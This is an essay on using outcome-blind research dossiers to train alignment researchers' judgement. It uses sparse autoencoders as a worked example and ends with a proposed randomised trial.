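Document 2 is the proposal itself, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Three researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, posted it on LessWrong on 13 December 2022: Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. They first made up data in which they knew the true features. There were 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They then trained sparse autoencoders to minimise

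(1/*h*) ‖*x* − *Dc*‖² + (α/*J*) Σ|*c*|

*x* is the original list of *h* numbers, *c* is the longer list of *J* entries, and *D* converts *c* back into an approximation of *x*. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises non-zero entries in *c*, with α setting the weight of that second penalty.

The team measured success by matching each true feature to the most similar learned one and averaging the similarities, where 1 is a perfect match. With a suitable α, the autoencoders recovered the true features almost completely, even when the longer list had eight times as many entries as there were true features.

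The results were much less clear on a real language model with 31 million parameters. Nobody knew its true features, so the team compared autoencoders of different sizes with each other, reasoning that they would agree if they had found the true features but could be wrong in many different ways. The average similarity never exceeded about 0.4. The team also found very weak evidence that the model had more than 100,000 features, about 400 for each of its 256 dimensions. If so, applying the method to the largest models might cost more than training them.

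In a reply to a commenter, the author mentions correcting the formula by adding missing averaging terms. The post doesn't show when this happened. Unless the preparer finds an early capture of the post, the packet uses the current text and flags the formula as edited.

Document 3 is the comment thread. The listing shows 23 comments, some of them clearly later than 2022, and the preparer keeps those dated 31 December or earlier. A few deserve a careful check because they could strongly influence a reader:

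- An Anthropic researcher writes that their team has been working on very similar things. They have found clear signs of the right settings on invented data, but none yet on real data.
- Members of another research team suggest that something is wrong with the assumptions behind the invented data, since the results don't carry over to the real model.
- A commenter proposes trying the method on data that clearly has few features, such as a dozen clusters of points, to see whether it finds features that aren't there.

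If the Anthropic comment is from 2022, the packet has to include it, because anyone could have read it. If it was written later, it belongs on the outcome sheet as something only insiders knew at the cutoff.

Document 4 provides a sceptical view from outside this line of work. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in an earlier language model can seem to stand for one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. Combinations of neurons can mislead people in the same way, and an autoencoder's features are combinations of neurons.

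| Document | Date | Version used | Removed, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paper on superposition | 14 September 2022 | arXiv copy from September 2022 | Names, acknowledgements and list of contributors, because readers may know what these people did next |
| 2. Interim report | 13 December 2022 | Current text, formula flagged as edited | Names, votes, tags and links from later posts, because they show what followed |
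| 3. Comments on the report | Each comment's own date | Everything up to 31 December 2022, oldest first | Names, votes and later comments |
| 4. Paper on BERT | April 2021 | First arXiv version | Names |

This packet contains fewer expert opinions than one for 2020 would, because neither the Alignment Newsletter nor the yearly reviews cover December 2022. A preparer could add the relevant part of Larsen and Lifland's 2022 overview, but the comments remain the best evidence of how informed people reacted.

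### The verdict form

The entries below are invented for illustration. Anyone who invents such entries already knows the outcome, so their score doesn't measure how hard the case was.

| Field | The reader's entry |
|---|---|
| What I already know | "I know roughly how neural networks work. I've never heard of this method." |
| Obvious simpler alternative | "Pick one concept, label some examples, and train a simple classifier to detect it in the network's activity." |
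| Decision | "Fund. I'd still spend six months of someone's time on this at a 25% chance of success." |
| Main reason | "It recovered the known features almost perfectly, and it's simple." |
| Most likely way to fail | "Cost. If a tiny model has 100,000 features, nobody will be able to afford this on a big one." |
| What would change my mind | "Train two autoencoders on the same network from different random starting points. If fewer than half the features matched, I'd ignore the idea." |
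| What I guessed | "Document 1 comes from a large lab, which is probably trying this too." |

The partners use the same three statements for every packet in the series, and the reader gives a probability for each:

1. By 30 June 2025, a team that includes none of the proposal's authors will have published results using the method. (80%)
2. By 30 June 2025, someone will have published results from using the method on an AI model that a company sells. (35%)
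3. By 30 June 2025, most published comparisons on practical tasks will show the method beating the obvious simpler alternative. (55%)

### What the live pages would have given away

A preparer who saved time by sending the reader links to the current pages would have ruined the case.

The web page for Document 1 is still dated 2022, but it now has a section on sparse coding that the arXiv copy lacks. In that section, Elhage and colleagues report that Sharkey's team has had "preliminary success" with a sparse autoencoder and add that the situation "seems quite optimistic". A reader could easily mistake this for an opinion from September 2022, three months before the interim report existed. One of the newer comments refers to a write-up that LessWrong dates to 1 February 2023, so at least part of the page was written after the cutoff.

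Below the text of the interim report, LessWrong lists later posts that link to it. One from July 2023 is titled "AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives". Another, from March 2024, reports that sparse autoencoders found "only 9/180 board state features" in a model trained on Othello. From this list alone, a reader could tell that people had taken up the method, that it did well in 2023 and that problems had appeared by the following spring.

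The worst leak is in the comments, where the report's author posted a retrospective. The author names two 2023 papers that used the method, predicts that sparse autoencoders will be central to the field for the foreseeable future, and lists regrets, including dividing the penalty by *J*, the number of entries. The author calls this "pretty silly" because it made the right settings harder to find.

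### The outcome sheet

The preparer's sheet has these dated entries:

- **April 2023.** In *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, the team reports that its plots for real and invented data now look much more alike.
- **September 2023.** Hoagy Cunningham and others, including Sharkey, post a paper on language models. The conference version is by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. On an automatic measure, the features are easier to interpret on average than single neurons or the results of other ways of splitting up the activity.
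- **October 2023.** Anthropic publishes a detailed study of a one-layer language model. It trains autoencoders on 8 billion data points, more than 500 times as many as Conjecture had, and splits 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features.
- **May 2024.** Anthropic applies the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it sells.
- **June 2024.** OpenAI applies it to GPT-4. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that performance improves predictably with size and that few entries go unused, even in the largest autoencoders.
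- **March 2025.** Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports negative results on a practical task and gives the method lower priority.
- **Last search: 5 December 2026.** Researchers are still publishing on the method and still disagree about what it is good for.

DeepMind's results matter most for the third statement. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect users' harmful requests from a language model's internal activity in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (2025). They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some disguised with tricks absent from the training examples.

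A linear probe, the simple classifier the reader named, worked almost perfectly. No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training examples. Detectors that combined about 20 features did well on examples like those in training, but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given only the autoencoder's reconstruction, which suggests that the autoencoder was losing relevant information.

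The autoencoders did help the team notice a flaw in its data. The harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a detector could have learned to recognise the formatting. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could spot such problems about as well. Smith and colleagues concluded that the method was not useless but was unlikely to transform the field, and that researchers had probably put too much work into it.

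The preparer also has to decide whose idea the dossier evaluates. *Comparing Anthropic's dictionary learning to ours*, which a member of Cunningham's team posted in October 2023, credits Conjecture's report with leading the way for both 2023 papers, but expresses uncertainty about how directly it influenced Anthropic. Anthropic was already working along similar lines, according to its researcher's comment. Sharkey's retrospective estimates that the report sped up progress by between 0.1 and 4 months. The three statements avoid this problem because they are about the method, which could succeed even if the report made little difference.

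### Scoring the form

| Statement | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another team publishes results | 80% | True (Anthropic, October 2023) | 0.04 |
| Someone applies it to a model on sale | 35% | True (Anthropic, May 2024) | 0.42 |
| It wins most practical comparisons | 55% | False | 0.30 |

The average is 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

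The third outcome needs some judgement because the preparer has no complete count of the comparisons. Smith and colleagues list other teams' negative results on detecting concepts, removing knowledge from a model and steering its behaviour. They also mention a few successes, mostly in narrow or contrived settings, such as recognising a particular kind of computer code. If the wording had been "a published comparison" instead of "most", one of these successes could have made the statement true, and the reader's score would then have been 0.20 instead of 0.30.

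The invented reader's reasons are more informative. The main reason was partly sound, because the method later found readable features in real models. The reader was wrong to worry about cost, since two companies had used the method on large models within 18 months. The reader also read too much into the figure of 100,000 features. In the retrospective, Sharkey regrets giving that figure because many people made this mistake despite the warnings.

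The experiment under "What would change my mind" was a better guide. *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, a 2025 paper, reports one such test in which only 30% of the features matched, and that result would have changed the reader's mind. The packet already contained a hint of this, a similarity of 0.4 between autoencoders of different sizes, but it was ambiguous because the autoencoders might just have needed more training, as Sharkey later suspected. A reader who noticed the low figure and lowered the third probability would have done well, but so would one who was simply pessimistic, and only their written reasons would show the difference.

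A careful reader could also have found a smaller flaw by working through the formula. Suppose the right value for an entry is 2, and the autoencoder gives *x*. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the total to minimise is

(2 − *x*)² + *x*

This is smallest when *x* is 1.5, so the autoencoder does best by giving too low a value. The retrospective lists this undershooting as an open problem, and a commenter replies with the same example. The example doesn't depend on later knowledge, so a preparer could fairly count it as something the reader missed.

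### Three end dates

The outcome sheet would give a different answer to "Did it work?" depending on when the preparer stopped the clock.

| Outcome fixed on | Entry under "Did it work?" |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2024 | Yes. It finds readable features, and two companies have applied it to large models. |
| 30 June 2025 | Partly. It finds readable features, but usually loses to simpler methods on practical tasks. |
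| 5 December 2026 | Partly, and researchers dispute how far to trust the features. |

A preparer in mid-2024 would have had little reason to hesitate. In an update that April, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale up sparse autoencoders and to study their basic science. Less than a year later, the team shifted its effort to other work.

Doubts were growing elsewhere too. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that standard quality measures gave broadly similar results for trained language models and for untrained ones with random settings. The commenter who asked whether the method would find features that weren't there had a similar worry. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) split features into smaller ones, such as "Einstein" into "scientist",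 "Germany" and "famous person". This casts doubt on the hope of finding a single correct list of features, though the team thinks the autoencoders may still be useful.

Even a few months of later writing could change the outcome a dossier records. Subhash and Josh, lead authors on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, had posted earlier results on the same question. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes their newer results as "substantially more negative". A preparer who stopped at the first post would have recorded a more favourable outcome.

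By late 2026 researchers were still using the method and still disagreed about it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), an October survey, separates "recoverability, interpretability, and utility", and the outcome sheet could use the same three categories. Conjecture showed that the method could recover the true features from invented data. Many of the features it finds in real models look interpretable, although that is weaker evidence than it once seemed. Its usefulness depends on the task.

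Reliability is still a problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders that behave alike may not contain the same features. In one comparison, an autoencoder trained on a tenth of the data scored 0.797 on a concept-detection test, while one trained on all the data scored 0.805. Good test scores therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found the model's true features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tries to diagnose and repair reliability problems in one common type of autoencoder, and cites a February 2026 paper on whether the method beats random baselines. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that some features still mix several meanings and that others are redundant.

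A more hopeful position paper, from a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, argues for using sparse autoencoders to "discover unknowns". This may suit them better than the tasks where linear probes beat them, because a linear probe can only detect a concept that someone has already thought to label.

Suppose the reader had given only one forecast, a 60% chance that "the method will work". It would have scored 0.16 with the mid-2024 answer. In 2025 it would have scored 0.36 if the preparer counted "partly" as a failure, and today the partners could disagree about how to score it. The score would have changed even though the decision to fund six months of work was the same reasonable bet throughout.

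Under the earlier advice to judge every case two and a half years after its cutoff, the judgment date is 30 June 2025, three months after DeepMind's negative results. With a two-year interval, the case would probably have counted as a success.

### A less famous case

Most alignment researchers know this story, and many have worked with sparse autoencoders, so the case can only be a demonstration for them. It could still be a test for a student or a researcher from another field, if they pass the usual check on what they remember.

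For an experienced reader, the same week of LessWrong posts offers something more obscure. On 11 December 2022, two days before Conjecture's report, Alex Altair posted *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research*. Cellular automata are simple grid worlds in which each cell changes according to fixed rules. In a reversible one, the rules also allow someone to work out the past from the present, as the laws of physics seem to. A preparer could sketch the dossier like this:

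- **Idea:** use reversible automata as toy worlds for studying what agents are and how they behave.
- **Cutoff:** 31 December 2022, as before.
- **Documents:** the post, its comments up to the cutoff, an earlier forum post about agents in an ordinary automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, and a textbook chapter on reversible automata.
- **Obvious simpler alternative:** the Game of Life itself, which is not reversible.
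- **Statements:** the same three, with the same dates.
- **Outcome:** for the preparer to look up and the reader to leave alone.

The statement about models on sale fits this idea badly, so a sensible reader would give it a probability close to zero. A preparer building a whole series would also pick the post at random from the month's list rather than for its title. The reader is much less likely to have heard what happened to the idea.

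## Does practice with dossiers improve research judgement?

There seems to be no published trial that tested alignment researchers' judgement after they practised on outcome-blind dossiers. The LessWrong question *deliberate practice for research* asks how to practise alignment research the way people practise chess or the piano. This is difficult because feedback takes very long, and the right action is often unclear even afterwards. The replies suggest exercises, but only one gives a result. Its writer spent about a week on physics puzzles and was still getting one in five test puzzles wrong.

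The evidence therefore has to come from neighbouring activities.

### Judging science from old evidence

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, came closest to testing people on dossiers. For 100 advances in AI, they gave people the same packets of earlier search results that they had given to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On questions about whether a described advance would happen by a certain date, people got 73.0% right and the model got 52.5%. On questions about which of several technical approaches would make an advance possible, people got 67.0% right and the model got 40.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

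The comparison with GPT-4o is not very informative, because the model's training data ends in October 2023, before any of the events, while the participants answered after many of them had happened. The participants skipped questions they thought they recognised, but Wu and colleagues admit that some familiarity may have remained. If the figures are even roughly right, people can learn a good deal about an advance from documents that predate it, and dossiers depend on that. But nobody in the study practised, so it can't show whether people improve with practice.

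### An hour of training

The best controlled evidence on training comes from geopolitical forecasting. From 2011 to 2015 the Good Judgment Project, a university team, competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment inside those tournaments. Each year volunteers chose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The team randomly assigned the volunteers to a short training course or to no training.

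The course never took more than an hour. The main version taught people to start from how often similar events happen, to average independent estimates, and to watch for common biases. In the first year a second version taught them to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. These are the average Brier scores:

| Tournament | No training | Training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
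| 2011–12, main course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenario course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These scores use the version that doubles the figure for yes-or-no questions, so the gains would be about 0.01 to 0.025 on the scale used for dossiers. The gains are small, but with 97 to 205 people in each group, the team found a statistically significant difference every year. The analysis leaves out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer in a year, which is a weakness because the groups were no longer purely random.

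Another result is less encouraging for dossiers, because practice with scores seems to have taught forecasters very little. Many forecasters returned for a second year after months of forecasting in which they could see their scores and ranks. Those without training did no better than untrained newcomers. Both groups averaged 0.39 in the second tournament, and in the third the returning forecasters averaged 0.36 and the newcomers 0.33. This comparison is less reliable than the one between trained and untrained groups, because the people who returned may have differed from those who joined later.

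With a dossier, the reader learns the outcome the same evening instead of months later, and has to compare written reasons with what happened. These differences might matter, and Chang and colleagues cite several older experiments in which feedback did improve people's probability estimates. But nobody has shown that the differences are enough to improve research judgement.

In the last tournament, trained forecasters marked which of the course's principles they had used in explaining each forecast. Forecasts explained with comparison classes (groups of similar past cases) tended to be more accurate. This doesn't prove that comparison classes caused the accuracy, since people may use them mainly on questions where a good one exists. Even so, a pair starting a series of dossiers would do well to take an hour of this training first, because it has better evidence behind it than anything else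 they will do.

Sage's pastcasting site gives immediate feedback, but comments on its launch don't establish whether this helps. One person who had used the site a bit was unsure whether it helped more than doing lots of forecasting on other platforms. Another thought that anyone who spent a lot of time forecasting might use it for an hour a day. A third was enthusiastic but had hardly used it, and asked for a review from someone who had used it more. None of the three reported a change in their scores.

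The doubtful user also said that knowing an event had happened sometimes misled them, because it had happened after the question's deadline. Dossier readers will face the same problem. They may know that a method eventually caught on and wrongly assume that it had done so by the date in the statement.

### When experience teaches

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, ask when a professional's intuition should be trusted. Kahneman had long studied errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but agreed on two conditions. The situation must provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next, and people need long practice at reading them, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

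Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before it shows up in blood tests. Stock pickers don't meet the first, because any public sign that a share will rise should already be reflected in its price.

Alignment research by itself fails the second condition, since results take months and people then argue about what they mean. Dossiers are meant to fix this by letting the reader learn the outcome quickly and by using statements with fixed wording to make it fairly clear. They still provide little practice. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and a reader might get through twenty packets in a year. But Kahneman and Klein also note that a child can learn to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. How many packets a reader needs depends on the subtlety of the cues, which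 is unknown.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease. Similarly, if a respected researcher calls an idea hopeless, students may avoid it, so nobody gets it to work and the researcher appears to have been right. This is another reason for outcome sheets to separate ideas that failed from ideas that nobody tried.

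### Can anyone predict research results?

If alignment research has valid cues, something in a proposal must distinguish the ideas that will work from those that won't. Human experts have not been good at finding it. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the experts' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, although they had written 18.6 papers on average and 68% had published on the topic they were judging.

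However, they spent only about nine minutes on each pair, while a dossier's reader has an evening. The 45 pairs are also too few to give a precise figure. People seem to do better in the social sciences. Vivalt (2026) reports in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* that earlier research found people's forecasts of study results have some predictive power but also systematic errors.

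Wen and colleagues' AI system is the best sign that research outcomes contain patterns someone could learn. Before training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% on the test pairs. The team then trained it on 6,000 older pairs, showing it only which idea had won, and it scored 77%. Every test pair included an idea published after the model's training data ended, so the model had learned something from past outcomes that still held for newer ideas.

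Part of the gain may come from consistency. The team showed the model each pair in both orders and marked it wrong if its answer changed. Under that rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so the untrained model may have lost many points because its answers changed with the order. Kahneman and Klein report that consistency also explains much of the advantage that simple formulas have over human judges. A reader can become more consistent by answering the same questions on every form, even without learning new cues.

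A person cannot practise on 6,000 pairs, because that would take about 900 hours at the experts' pace. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% after training on the same pairs. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasoned better and knew more recent research. A beginner may similarly get less from dossiers than someone who already knows the field.

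### A short test of taste

To find out whether dossiers work, someone needs a way to measure research taste that doesn't take years. MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 junior AI safety researchers with mentors in each cohort, tried one in 2026. Applicants judged an invented research direction in a structured exercise, which was optional for each group of mentors. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the results of 393 applicants with the mentors' later decisions about whom to put on their ranked lists:

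| Grade on the exercise | Applicants | Share that mentors ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 12% |

A randomly chosen ranked applicant scored higher on the exercise than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A composite score for research, technical and soft skills, based on the rest of the application, did about equally well at 62%. The correlation between the two scores was 0.03, so the exercise seems to measure something that the composite score misses.

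The exercise may look better than it is because mentors apparently saw the scores. MATS describes them disregarding the high scores of applicants flagged for misusing AI. If mentors used the scores in their rankings, the scores would predict the rankings even if scoring well had nothing to do with taste. But the flagged applicants scored as high as the top group on average, so including them probably makes the exercise look weaker.

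A larger problem is that a mentor's ranking is an opinion about an applicant, formed before the fellowship's research begins. Such opinions may be a poor standard, given how little the researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues agreed. Comparing the fellows' scores with how their projects turned out over the next few years would be more informative.

### Old lessons and fashions

A reader who practises on ideas from 2019 is learning about a field with much weaker AI models. Some methods that failed then would work now, as in the invented case, where a second team succeeded in 2024. A reader could conclude from that packet that "training a model to find mistakes doesn't work", which is out of date. The lesson that success on easy questions is weak evidence about hard ones is probably still true.

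Wen and colleagues' result suggests that some lessons carry over, though the papers they used came mostly from a two-year period. Two partners can test this by mixing in packets with recent cutoff dates. If a reader improves only on the older packets, the lessons aren't carrying over.

Readers could also raise their scores by learning what the field likes. The worked example on sparse autoencoders has this problem. Its first two statements, about other teams' results and commercial models, can come true just because a method is popular. A reader who learned to spot popular methods would do well on both without being able to tell whether those methods work.

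The remedy is to measure taste only by the forecast of whether an idea will work if someone tests it. It also helps to include cases from other research communities, whose fashions the reader doesn't share. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah suggests looking for nearby schools with different taste and stating the strongest version of their view.

### What the documents leave out

A dossier can't replace hands-on experience, because people who were there when the research was done knew things that nobody wrote down, such as how often the experiments crashed or whether the author tended to exaggerate. Olah warns that no one can have research taste in a vacuum, and advises people without hands-on experience to help with someone else's project.

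Interviews can recover some of this knowledge. The nurses in Kahneman and Klein's example could not at first explain how they recognised an infection. When researchers asked them about specific cases, the interviews revealed a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A later project used the findings to train new nurses. A preparer could likewise interview one of the dossier's original researchers about specific decisions and attach the answers to the outcome sheet, although hindsight would affect what the researcher remembered.

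Many real decisions also rest on documents alone. A grant-maker reading a stranger's application, or a student choosing from a list of projects, knows little more than a dossier's reader does. Dossiers are better practice for those decisions than for the daily choices of someone running experiments.

### The cost in hours

Suppose a packet takes eight hours to prepare and three to read. Twenty packets then take 220 hours, or five and a half working weeks. That is enough time for a small research project, which would teach practical skills and might produce a result. If ten people read each packet, dividing the preparation time among them reduces the total to 3.8 hours per reader for each packet, or 76 hours for twenty.

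Doing more research doesn't automatically improve research judgement. Gwern Branwen's *Fake Journal Club* points out that people can commute for decades without becoming racing drivers, and can read papers for decades and still misunderstand what a p-value means. The forecasters who returned for a second year without improving fit this argument, but their results would count equally against dossiers if working through packets also turned out to be routine.

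AI may also shorten the time the skill stays useful. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently 24 human experts and 20 AI models chose experiments on eight machine-learning problems. They estimate that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time of the best human attempts to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the usual cost of a human attempt. The margin of error is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient), and the problems had clear scores and quick feedback, which many alignment proposals lack. On the safety proposals in Baig and colleagues' study, models still did worse than researchers. Even so, the value of spending a year on dossiers depends partly on how long people will keep making these judgements without much help from AI.

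### A trial that would settle the question

A fellowship such as MATS would be a good place for a trial because it brings together many junior researchers. The organisers could recruit 240 people over two cohorts and assign them at random to three groups of 80. Everyone would first take the hour of forecasting training, so that the trial measured what dossiers add to it. For the next twelve weeks:

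- The dossier group works through 24 packets, two a week, and opens each outcome sheet after committing to a verdict.
- The open group gets the same packets with the outcome sheets on top, and writes a page on each about what people should have noticed at the time.
- The research group spends the same 72 hours on its own projects.

The preparers would need about 30 packets so that readers could return cases they already knew. Comparison with the open group would test whether hiding the outcome makes a difference, and comparison with the research group would test whether the hours are well spent.

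With 80 people in each group, the trial would reliably detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations or more. The Good Judgment Project's training made a difference of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, so the trial could miss a benefit at the low end of that range. Testing participants at the start as well as the end would make the trial more sensitive.

The final test should use ideas whose outcomes nobody knows yet, because then neither leakage nor memory can help. Wu and colleagues have made a "Time Capsule" of questions like this about science, including when AI systems will reach particular benchmark scores. With alignment ideas, the organisers might wait years, and nobody would ever test many of the ideas. It would be better to pay for the experiments. The test could go like this:

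1. The organisers draw 40 current proposals at random from the forums, among those that someone could try within a few days.
2. Every participant reads them and gives a probability that each will beat its obvious simpler alternative.
3. The organisers seal the forecasts.
4. An AI coding agent runs all 40 comparisons to a plan fixed in advance, and researchers who haven't seen the forecasts check the work.
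5. The organisers compare the groups' average Brier scores.

Jaffe and Sherburn already use a fixed coding agent to run the experiments that people and models propose, so that programming skill doesn't affect the score. Running every experiment would also deal with the bias towards fashionable ideas, because unpopular ones would be tested too. But some of the most important proposals take far longer than a few days to try. The organisers could add forecasts about a dozen of those and score the forecasts two years later.

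Whoever runs the study should publish the plan before starting and include everyone assigned to a group in the results, even people who gave up after five packets. If many people give up, that is a serious fault in the exercise, and leaving them out would hide it. A pilot with twenty people would show whether this is likely and how long the packets take.

If the dossier group did clearly better than the other two, the exercise would be worth the time it takes. If the open group did equally well, people could study old cases with the outcomes visible and skip the redaction, the sealed envelopes and most of the preparer's work. If the research group matched or beat both, the fellows' time would be better spent on their own projects.
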